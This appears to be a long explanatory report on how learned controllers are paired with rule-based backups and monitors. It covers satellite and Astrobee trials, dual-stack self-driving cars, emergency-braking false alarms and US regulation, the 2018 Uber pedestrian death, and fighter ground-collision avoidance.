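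The noisy measurements also made the learned policy's thrust commands chatter in a run with the spacecraft filter switched off, so a filter is not the only possible source of chattering. In that run, the drone drifted off course towards a wall of the room, and a second filter, which protected the drone itself, had to push it away. The same happened with the spacecraft filter switched on.

The scale of the model probably made the noise worse. Speeds in the room are multiplied by 6.5 in the simulated space, so a wobble of 5 cm/s becomes 0.33 m/s, more than the 0.3 m/s the filter allowed at the starting distance of 48 m. A real spacecraft would not wobble like a quadrotor, but its sensors would still have errors.

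### What the schedule made easier

In a scheduled handover, people choose when a trusted controller passes control to a learned one. An emergency takeover returns control to a backup, and its timing and the state the backup starts from depend on the learned policy's mistake. Most of the two orbital teams' measurements concern scheduled handovers. They show that a policy can start from a docked robot or a gently turning satellite and complete short manoeuvres. The only emergency takeover was Astrobee's, and the published account gives no figure for how much room it needed.

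Both machines also had a safe default that most machines in the earlier tests lacked. InnoCube could safely do nothing, and Astrobee could hover in a weightless cabin. Both had time to spare because the forces on them were small and they changed speed slowly. The Cessna and the X-62A could not stop in mid-air, and the race car at 1.5 m/s needed its monitor to act within a second.

A short window can also end before a slow problem has developed. InnoCube's wheels gradually build up momentum as they counter small disturbances, the largest of which comes from the satellite's own magnetism acting against the Earth's field. Onboard coils cancel most of this disturbance. The published figures and a field of about 40 microtesla imply that the remainder could, in the worst alignment, bring the long-axis wheel to its 700 rpm limit in roughly 16 minutes, after which the wheel could no longer counter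 it. Removing the stored momentum with the coils takes more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes), so it can't be done within a 15-minute window.

Djebko and colleagues plan longer experiments in which a learned policy also controls the coils. The wheels could then carry more momentum when a window ends or the monitor trips, so switching them off would test the idle state harder than any of the published flights did.

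## Cars that run a learned driver beside a rule-based one

A car in traffic can't wait out a fault as the satellite could, so some developers give it a second program that can also drive. The learned driver is usually an *end-to-end* system, a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a *trajectory*, the path and speed the car should follow over the next few seconds. A *conventional stack* runs beside it, using separate programs to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a trajectory under written rules. Other developers run a check instead of a second driver.

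A car's level of automation determines how much it depends on the second program. At Level 2, a human driver supervises and stays responsible throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, such as a dry motorway in daylight, but the driver must be able to take over within a few seconds. At Level 4, the car needs no driver in the places and conditions it was built for.

### NVIDIA's two stacks in a Mercedes

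NVIDIA supplies Mercedes-Benz with driving software that uses an end-to-end network for "core driving" and a parallel conventional stack for safety. The software powers MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system for city streets that Mercedes introduced with its CLA saloon. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced the same combination of network and conventional stack for the S-Class.

The public accounts differ on what happens when the two stacks disagree:

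- heise online's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++* describes a veto. The network generates ideas for driving, and the conventional stack checks them.
- RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) describes a choice between two paths. The car takes the safest and most comfortable one, which NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq reportedly said is usually the network's.
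- TechInformed (2026) quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on a confidence test. When confidence is low, a "policy and safety evaluator" returns to the simpler stack.

These rules can give different results on the same street. Suppose a van has double-parked, the network plans to pass it through the oncoming lane, and the conventional stack plans to wait. A veto would let the car pass if the oncoming lane was clear. A selector choosing between the two paths might make the car wait even though passing was safe, depending on how it weighed progress against risk. A confidence test might return control to the conventional stack without comparing the paths. NVIDIA's software may combine all three, but the company's announcements and product pages don't describe the rule.

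They don't give a return condition either. If the selector picks a path from scratch at every planning step, the network drives again as soon as its path is selected, and that rule alone doesn't prevent chattering.

Both stacks use the same sensors, and RoboHorizon reports that they run on a single chip, so a chip fault or a blinded camera could affect both. For Level 4 cars, NVIDIA plans a main computer and a separate redundant one, Hawkins reports in *I tested Nvidia’s Tesla Full Self-Driving competitor*. In August 2026, NVIDIA advertised a "dual-stack architecture" with a safety-certified conventional stack. A later version of its product page mentions only "independent safety safeguards", which could mean a second driver or just a check.

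### Waymo's check on each trajectory

In Waymo's driverless robotaxis, a learned model proposes trajectories and a separate onboard layer verifies them, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as "a hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo uses this layer because even the best models "still hallucinate", Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads its onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

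The layer overrides the model whenever they disagree, but neither post explains what the car does next. It could follow another of the model's trajectories, a conventional plan or a braking path, and the choice would make a large difference in traffic. The posts also don't explain when the model's proposals become eligible again after a rejection.

The check is partly learned and could make the same mistake as the driver. Waymo's 2025 post describes a model in which one part combines the sensor data into a list of objects, and another part uses that list to produce both the trajectories and signals for validating them. If the model overlooks a cyclist, the trajectory may run through the cyclist and the validation signals may show an empty road. The check would catch the mistake only if it also had an independent view of the road, and Waymo doesn't say whether it has one.

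### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

In 2024 Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, presented a scheme with three parts. The Primary and the Fallback are both complete driving systems, and the Guardian only checks whether the Primary's trajectory is valid. If it is, the car follows the Primary. Otherwise it follows the Fallback, which keeps driving instead of stopping the car.

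Mobileye says it uses this scheme because majority voting works only for yes-or-no decisions. If three systems place the centre of the lane at 0, 0.4 and 0.9 m from the car, no two agree. But the Guardian can still check whether the 0 m estimate is close enough.

Mobileye's slides claim that the scheme keeps the benefit of a majority vote. Suppose each part fails with probability ε, independently of the others. The car then gets a wrong answer in three cases:

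- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it: ε².
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects it and the Fallback is wrong too: ε²(1 − ε).
- The Primary is right, the Guardian rejects it and the Fallback is wrong: ε²(1 − ε).

The total failure rate is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote among three. If each part fails once in 100 decisions, the whole system fails about once in 3,400.

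The calculation assumes that the three parts fail independently. If one decision in 1,000 involves a fault that makes all three fail at once, such as a failure in a shared sensor, the system fails about once in 770 decisions. Mobileye has long tried to avoid shared faults. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company said it was developing two completely separate self-driving systems.

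Mobileye's rule, as published, has no memory, so it returns control to the Primary as soon as the Guardian accepts one of the Primary's trajectories. The Guardian doesn't check the Fallback, much as the race car's monitor never checked the gap-follower.

BMW's Personal Pilot, a Level 3 system, uses a similar design with a more explicit trigger. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a "comfort channel" normally drives, using combined data from all the sensors. Each type of sensor also has its own safety constraints, and the car switches to a safe fallback trajectory if it violates two or more of them. It is unclear from the description whether the comfort channel is learned, so the system may be a conventional driver with a conventional backup.

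Requiring two violations reduces false alarms. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports Mobileye's point that if a car has three sensors and brakes whenever any one of them signals danger, it brakes needlessly three times as often. If each sensor independently raised a false alarm in 1% of checks, that rule would brake in about 3% of checks and a two-out-of-three rule in about 0.03%. However, a two-out-of-three rule doesn't trigger the fallback for a danger that only one sensor can detect.

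### Why two drivers are harder to arbitrate than a driver and a brake

When the backup is a brake, the monitor only has to check whether the car can still stop in time. A second driver produces its own full plan, and both plans may be reasonable. For example, one may pass a parked van while the other waits behind it. A difference between the plans is therefore not evidence of a fault, and a monitor that switched whenever they differed would switch constantly.

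The monitor needs a common scale to compare the plans, and any scale favours some kinds of driving. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) specifies one in full. It assigns a risk to each place on the road, with separate terms for crossing lane markings, driving in a forbidden lane, being at an intersection and leaving the road. A program adds up the risks at each point along the learned driver's trajectory and uses the highest total to decide whether to intervene. An average could hide a single dangerous moment on a long, safe path. Engineers still have to choose how heavily to weigh crossing a solid line against driving close to a cyclist.

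### A half-finished lane change

The learned and rule-based drivers plan from different assumptions about what the car will do next, so switching between them halfway through a manoeuvre can be worse than following either plan throughout.

A car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the right-hand lane, 50 m behind a lorry doing 20 m/s. In the left lane, a faster car is 60 m behind, doing 35 m/s, and its driver never reacts. The learned driver plans to move left over 5 seconds while accelerating at 2 m/s² to 35 m/s. The faster car gains 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 m during the manoeuvre and ends up 35 m behind. The conventional stack would stay in the lane and brake gently at 1 m/s² to the lorry's speed, ending up 37.5 m behind it. Both plans are safe, and the learned one just meets the monitor's requirement of a one-second gap to the car behind, which is 35 m at 35 m/s.

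Halfway through the lane change, at 2.5 seconds, the car straddles the line, travelling at 30 m/s and moving left at about 1.1 m/s. The lorry is 31 m ahead and the faster car is 41 m behind. A small measurement error then puts the faster car's speed at 36 m/s instead of 35. The predicted final gap falls to 32 m, below the 36 m the rule requires, so the conventional stack takes over to steer back behind the lorry.

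With a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², the car takes 1.1 seconds to stop moving left and drifts another 0.6 m into the left lane in that time. It brakes at 3 m/s² and leaves that lane 2.9 seconds after the takeover. By then it has slowed to about 21 m/s, and the faster car is 14 m behind and one second from hitting it.

| What the car does | Smallest gap to the lorry while in its lane | Smallest gap to the faster car while in its lane |
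|---|---|---|
| Learned plan throughout | 21 m | 35 m |
| Conventional plan throughout | 37.5 m | Never enters the lane |
| Switch at the halfway point | 15 m | 14 m |

The monitor intervened over a shortfall of 4 m and lost 21 m. Giving control back quickly wouldn't help, because the backup's braking has already used up part of the gap. If the learned driver resumed its plan after 1.1 seconds, the final gap would be only 17 m. The plan would then fail the test even with the correct speed, so the alarm, which was false at first, would be correct.

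One remedy is to require more evidence to abandon a manoeuvre than to start it. If the rule required a one-second gap to begin the lane change but only half a second to continue, the faulty measurement would have changed nothing. Another is to let the backup finish the lane change, which in this example is much safer than turning back. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) lists coherence between the two channels among its design principles. However, two drivers designed to agree on how to handle a lane change are also more likely to make the same mistake during one.

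### Stopping as a fallback

If neither stack can continue, the response depends on the level of automation. In its safety report, NVIDIA says that a Level 2 system must detect a failure and return control to the driver. Level 3 and 4 systems must keep operating until they reach a *minimal-risk condition*, usually a stop in a safe place. If there is significant danger, the car should come to a safe stop.

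Returning control to a driver takes time, and a car at 30 m/s covers 60 m in two seconds. Mercedes therefore requires drivers using MB.Drive Assist Pro to keep their hands on the wheel. Lucas Bolster, who manages automated driving at Mercedes, says in *I Tried Mercedes' Answer To Tesla Full Self-Driving. It Handles City Streets* that drivers react more slowly once they let go.

Stopping can also be dangerous. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines remotely driven cars that brake when the radio link fails. Its simulation found a non-negligible chance that the vehicle behind would hit the braking car, and its analysis also covers the case where that vehicle is a large truck. Any backup that only brakes has the same problem. In the lane-change example, a car whose backup braked at 3 m/s² without leaving the left lane would be hit after 3.8 seconds, at a speed difference of about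 60 km/h, if the other driver did nothing. The other driver would probably brake, but the manoeuvre would then be safe only if someone outside the system reacted.

### What the published figures count

None of the documents described here from NVIDIA, Mercedes, Waymo or Mobileye gives the number of times the backup overruled the primary controller on the road. For NVIDIA, the nearest thing to a figure is Tariq's "usually", which is public only as a paraphrase. Waymo's two posts give no counts of rejected trajectories or fallback stops, although the company also files reports with regulators. Waymo claims more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but that figure covers the whole system and does not isolate the validation layer's contribution. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets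 a target that failures be no more frequent than those of human drivers, but gives no measured rate.

Independent observers have reported on a few rides in Mercedes test cars. A heise online reporter counted three situations that a pre-series CLA handled imperfectly in 45 minutes in San Francisco, none of them dangerous. In one, the car drove too close to oncoming traffic. George's car got "a little tripped up" by a double-parked vehicle. These reports describe awkward driving but don't show which stack caused it.

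The companies' own claims are more favourable, or at least vaguer. Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes told heise online that the system made the right decision 90% of the time in a test in Stuttgart, which the reporter took to mean that the driver would have had to intervene in one situation out of ten. Neither said what counts as a situation. Ali Kani of NVIDIA told Hawkins that drivers took over about as often as with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, but gave no numbers. In March 2026, NVIDIA reported a 22-minute San Francisco drive without a disengagement, according to Tech Newsday's *Nvidia demonstrates hands-free driving system in Mercedes test ride* (2026). With so short a drive, the true rate could still be as high as one disengagement every seven minutes, at 95% confidence.

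Even a large count of disengagements would be hard to interpret for this car. The human driver can steer around a pothole or press the accelerator without switching the system off, so a correction may not be counted. A disengagement also means that the driver thought the whole system fell short. When the conventional stack corrects the network, the driver has no reason to intervene, and the count does not rise.

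The clearest figures for a backup's effect on a learned driver come from older simulations in *SafetyNet* (2021), where a rule-based layer checked a learned planner's trajectories and could replace them with a fallback trajectory. Turning the layer on reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%. The layer intervened mainly when a trajectory went off the drivable surface, met the predicted path of another road user, left an infeasible gap to another vehicle, changed the steering too abruptly or touched a stationary obstacle. It also made the car drive more conservatively, which increased overly passive driving by 29.5%.

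## Emergency braking that fires for nothing, or is held back

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has far more road miles behind it than any other safety layer described so far. A human driver is the primary controller, and the backup can only brake. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that about 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 had AEB. With so many cars on the road, errors turn up that no test programme would find. Most of the public record concerns cars that braked for nothing. The best-known case of braking being held back is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, after engineers had delayed a test car's emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

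### When the brakes come on and when they release

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) software tracks the objects ahead with radar, cameras or both. Its basic measure is the *time to collision*, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 30 m behind a stopped van, has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Systems usually warn the driver first. If the time keeps falling, they apply the brakes, or add braking force if the driver is braking too gently.

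A short time to collision is common in normal driving, such as when a car on a bend points at the guardrail for a moment. The software therefore also has to classify the object and predict whether it will be in the car's path. Radar measures distance and speed well but gives little information about shape, so a steel plate or an overhead sign can look like a stopped car. A camera can tell them apart, except when darkness, glare or shadows cause errors. Many designs brake hard only if the two sensors agree, which has the same drawback as BMW's two-violation rule. If each sensor independently misses 5% of real obstacles, a system that needs both will miss almost 10%.

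The system needs a separate condition for releasing the brakes. Suppose it brakes at 8 m/s² whenever the time to collision is 1.5 seconds or less. The car behind the van starts braking at 30 m and needs 25 m to stop. When it has slowed to 4 m/s, it is 6 m from the van, and the time to collision is back to 1.5 seconds. If the software released the brakes there, the car would chatter like the robot at the wall. Designers avoid this by holding the brakes until the car has stopped, the path is clear or the driver overrides the system, usually with the accelerator.

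The threshold is harder to choose at high speed. To avoid a stopped car, a driver can also steer. Moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, while the time needed for braking grows with speed:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop at 8 m/s² | Latest time to collision for braking | Latest for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 0.5 s | 0.9 s |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
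| 80 km/h | 31 m | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |

Below about 50 km/h, the system can wait until steering can no longer prevent a collision, so it rarely interrupts a driver who plans to steer around the car ahead. At 100 km/h, it has to brake while the driver still has 0.8 seconds to swerve. During that time, the sensor data may not distinguish a driver about to overtake from one who has fallen asleep. Braking early therefore interrupts the overtaking driver too, while waiting lets the sleeping driver hit the car ahead, though more slowly than without braking.

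### One wrong decision in a million

Emergencies are so rare that most of the emergency braking by even a very accurate system can be false alarms. Americans drive light vehicles roughly 3 trillion miles a year, and NHTSA counted nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving them in 2019. That is about one crash every 1.4 million miles.

A fleet of about 830,000 cars, each driven 12,000 miles a year, covers about 10 billion miles. Without AEB, it would have about 7,300 rear-end crashes a year. NHTSA cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, that AEB halves front-to-rear crashes, so the system would prevent about 3,700 a year.

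If each car passes ten objects per mile that the software has to judge, such as parked cars, signs and bridges, the fleet's software makes 100 billion judgements a year. If one in a million of these wrongly makes a car brake, the fleet has 100,000 false interventions a year, or 27 for every crash prevented. More than 96% of the system's interventions would then be false, not counting those for dangers that the driver would have dealt with anyway. To have only one false intervention for every crash prevented, the software could wrongly brake only once in 27 million judgements.

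A driver in this fleet would experience a false intervention about every eight years and a prevented crash about once in 230 years. Most drivers would therefore experience only false interventions, even though the system was working well.

The false interventions matter less if they seldom hurt anyone. If one in 1,000 led to a crash, they would cause 100 crashes a year, against the 3,700 prevented. If an earlier threshold prevented another 370 crashes but doubled the number of false interventions, it would be worth having as long as fewer than one in 270 of the additional interventions caused a crash. This count treats all crashes alike, though, and being hit from behind at motorway speed is worse than a bump in a queue.

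### What the US investigations found

NHTSA has spent years investigating complaints about false braking. It opened its largest automatic emergency braking case in February 2022, covering about 1.7 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords, with 278 complaints and six alleged crashes (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2022). Owners reported that their cars braked hard with nothing in front of them.

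By April 2024, when NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the totals from all sources had reached 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. Ratchet+Wrench's *47 Crashes, 93 Injuries Lead to NHTSA Escalating Honda Investigation* reports 2,876 complaints and puts the number of cars at about 3 million. At least 46 of the 93 injury incidents involved no reported crash. If those reports are accurate, the braking itself probably hurt people, so it can do harm even when no other car is near.

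Honda told the investigators that some customers may not have understood the system's limits. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the fault or called it normal operation. A rare false intervention is hard to reproduce in a workshop, so a dealer's failure to find it is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

A second Honda case covers 295,125 Insights and Passports. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists reports on 475 vehicles and three alleged crashes. Its summary table lists three injury incidents with eight people hurt, but its text mentions two reports of injury.

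The Tesla case, which drew more attention, involved cars that slowed suddenly while Autopilot, Full Self-Driving or adaptive cruise control was in use. NHTSA opened the case, covering 416,000 cars, in February 2022 with 354 complaints, according to *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case, states that the fault was separate from AEB. The mistaken braking therefore came from the controller that was driving, not from a safety layer overriding it.

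The car typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface. Most drivers overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. The regulator noted that some of the data was consistent with Tesla's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which removed the radar readings that might have differed from the cameras'.

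In late 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars for a separate fault, in which a software update could falsely trigger collision warnings or automatic emergency braking. It fixed them with another update.

| Vehicles | Vehicles covered | Reports | Alleged crashes | Injury incidents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–2022 | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 | Upgraded April 2024 |
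| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–2023 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 2 or 3 | Upgraded January 2025 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–2022 (driver assistance, not AEB) | 695,000 | about 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed June 2026, no recall |

Neither Honda investigation appears to have led to a recall so far. In 2026 a jury found for Honda in a class action over the same braking system in some CR-Vs and Accords, according to CarComplaints.com's *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial*. Honda had argued that an imperfect system can still prevent collisions, and that occasional mistakes don't make it defective. The verdict doesn't show how often the cars braked when they shouldn't have.

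NHTSA closed the Tesla case because it found no collisions and a low hazard. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not lose enough speed for the following car to hit them. The agency said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. After two software updates in early 2022 that targeted the problem, complaints to the agency fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

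Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often a system makes errors. Tesla had 25,731 reports and NHTSA had received 1,182, or about 22 at Tesla for each one at NHTSA. The counts also depend on publicity, and NHTSA noticed that Tesla complaints coincided with a recall, press coverage and the opening of its own investigation. Reports per car therefore can't show whether Honda's system was better or worse than Tesla's.

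The crash counts allow a rough comparison with the benefit. If the 3 million Hondas drove 12,000 miles a year for three years, they covered about 100 billion miles. At the national rate, they would have had about 73,000 rear-end crashes without AEB. If Honda's system worked as well as the average AEB system, it prevented about 37,000 of them, against 47 crashes that drivers blamed on it. Even if only one such crash in 100 was reported, the system would have prevented about eight crashes for every one attributed to needless braking. Honda's system may not match the average, however.

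False braking may be more dangerous in a large truck, because a truck stopped in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it for much longer than a Tesla that slows by 15 mph. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks, some of which had braked to a complete stop in their lane. Truckers blamed shadows from overpasses, or guardrails on curves. The trucking magazine Land Line reported in late 2026 that the investigation was still open.

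### One second of suppressed braking in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driven by Uber's experimental software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, which had radar, cameras and a laser scanner, first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, while travelling at about 44 mph.

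| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No prediction, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from the laser scanner) | Stationary, not in the path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the path |
| About 4 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
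| 1.5 | Unknown | Partly in the path, so the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path, too late to steer |

The sensors detected her, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore could not work out that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

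At 1.2 seconds, the software recognised an emergency, and a rule that Uber called *action suppression* took effect. The car held back its planned emergency braking for one second to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

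At the end of that second, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, the car could no longer avoid the collision, so it sounded the alert and began to slow gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was traveling at about 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

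When the one-second suppression of braking began, the car was doing about 43 mph and had roughly 22 m to go. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have needed an estimated 26 m to stop, and would have hit the pedestrian at about 17 mph, or somewhat faster because brakes take time to build up force. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive that than the actual impact at 39 mph. To stop in time, the car needed to recognise the danger earlier. At 2.6 seconds before impact it still had about 50 m and needed less than 30 m to stop, so consistent tracking could have saved her even with the one-second delay, as long as the car then braked hard.

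Uber switched off the car's built-in Volvo automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake unit had not been designed to choose between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the results suggest that an ordinary braking system, which doesn't have to avoid interrupting a learned driver, would probably have prevented the death.

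With the factory system off and the software's braking suppressed, the operator was the last backup. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB found that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to counter people's tendency to pay less attention when automation usually works. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one.

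Uber had in effect set the threshold as far as it could go toward avoiding false interventions, and relied on the operator to respond to the emergencies the system then missed. The pilots in the NASA and X-62A tests could also take over, but they had trained for it and knew they might have to at any moment. An operator alone at night on a familiar route, in a car that nearly always drives correctly, has little reason to expect an emergency in the next second.

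After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, let the car brake to reduce the severity of a collision it could not avoid, and kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking active during automated driving. Its cars returned to public roads in December 2018, and in 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer.

### What the US rule tests

NHTSA's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on nearly all new cars and light trucks. The system must brake for a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 90 mph and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. In track tests, the car must not touch the vehicle in front at speeds up to 62 mph, and it must avoid pedestrian dummies, including in the dark. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

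Two tests cover false activations. NHTSA named them in its 2023 proposal as the steel trench plate and the pass-through:

- The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay over a trench.
- The car drives at 80 km/h between two parked cars, one on either side of its lane.

In both, the AEB must not add more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration to any braking by the driver. A typical Tesla incident, in which the car slowed by 15 mph in two seconds, would exceed that limit at 0.34 g. The mildest, in which it slowed by 10 mph in three seconds, would pass at 0.15 g.

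These tests reproduce two well-known causes of false braking, cars close to the lane and radar reflections from the plate. They cannot measure how often a car brakes falsely, and one that did so once in 100,000 miles would almost certainly pass both. So would a car that braked for shadows, because neither test includes any. NHTSA sets no limit on how often a car may brake falsely in use, whereas the engineers of ground-collision avoidance for fighters count needless recoveries against their system. NHTSA considered replacing the tests with a requirement that makers document their design process or that cars store data, but it kept the tests.

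### The makers' objections

In June 2024, several manufacturers and the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. NHTSA rejected the main requests in November 2024, in a notice with the same title as the rule.

Their largest objection was to the ban on any contact. The Alliance pointed out that only one vehicle in NHTSA's 2023 tests avoided the vehicle ahead in every scenario and at every speed, and that it still failed some runs of the hardest test. The Alliance said that one car passing some of the time does not show that the whole fleet can comply. NHTSA replied that this car cost less than the market average and was not designed for the rule. It also cited IIHS tests at 70 km/h, in which the share of vehicles that avoided the target on every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. It added that the law allows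 a standard to force makers to develop technology that does not yet exist.

The carmakers asked to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, but that would have made little difference to when the brakes come on. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs only about half a metre to lose its last 10 km/h, so at 80 km/h it could start braking only about 0.02 seconds later. The Alliance cited NHTSA tests in which the time to collision at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds.

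That variation made the makers' request for repeat runs more important. They wanted a car to pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven, as some ordinary brake tests allow. Suppose a car avoids contact in 95% of runs and has to pass 20 different tests. Its chance of passing them all is 36% with one run per test, and 93% if it needs only five successes out of seven in each. To have a 95% chance with single runs, the car could fail only about one run in 400. NHTSA answered that brake tests are different, and that every maker has to build in enough margin for each car it sells to meet the minimum.

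More margin generally means braking earlier, and the table of braking distances shows why this worries carmakers at high speed. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* quotes the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, as saying the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". NHTSA says it regulates the result and leaves the timing and force of the braking to carmakers. But a car has to brake before the driver's last chance to swerve to pass a no-contact test at 100 km/h, unless better sensors and predictions can tell which drivers will swerve.

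The makers also wanted a button to turn the system off, but the rule bans any control whose only purpose is to disable AEB. It does let the car deactivate the system automatically in certain situations. Honda owners in the class action could switch theirs off, and some stopped driving their cars anyway. The ban protects drivers who would otherwise disable AEB after one bad experience, but it leaves owners whose cars brake for nothing without a remedy until the maker finds the fault.

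In January 2025, the Alliance took the rule to a federal appeals court. The court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. Two years earlier, NHTSA had cited the fleet's progress as proof that makers could meet the 2029 deadline.

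The delay is still a proposal, so the 2029 deadline stands for now. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay", as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. NHTSA has asked the public and automakers for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, and will accept comments for 60 days after the proposal is officially published.

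## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

When a fighter jet is about to hit the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot, pulls up and gives control back. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014 and on F-35s since 2019. Pilots had complained that their safety equipment reacted too early, so the engineers measured how late pilots pull up on their own and made the system act later than that.

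Automatic ground-collision avoidance guards against *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually because of disorientation, distraction or loss of consciousness in a hard turn. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Engineers had already put six warning systems on the F-16, but Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2016 that the accident rate per flying hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a conscious pilot needs it early, often before there is any real danger. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) found that pilots quickly learned to ignore such warnings or switched the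 equipment off.

### Predicting the pull-up

The backup knows one manoeuvre: roll the wings level, then pull up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, describe the cycle that the software repeats throughout a flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started the manoeuvre now.
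2. It selects an area ahead of the aircraft on a stored terrain map. The area is usually a fan, which bends into a turn. In a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction.
3. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the terrain.
4. If the predicted path touches that profile anywhere, it requests the recovery.

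Satellite and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on the map, so the system needs no forward-looking sensor. The first version, in the 1980s, used a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below and could not detect a mountain ahead.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance uses the Simplex test in which the monitor simulates the backup from the current state. The prediction includes the delay before the aircraft responds and the climb after the pull-up, and depends on the aircraft's weight, load and thrust (Skoog, 2009, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, NASA slides).

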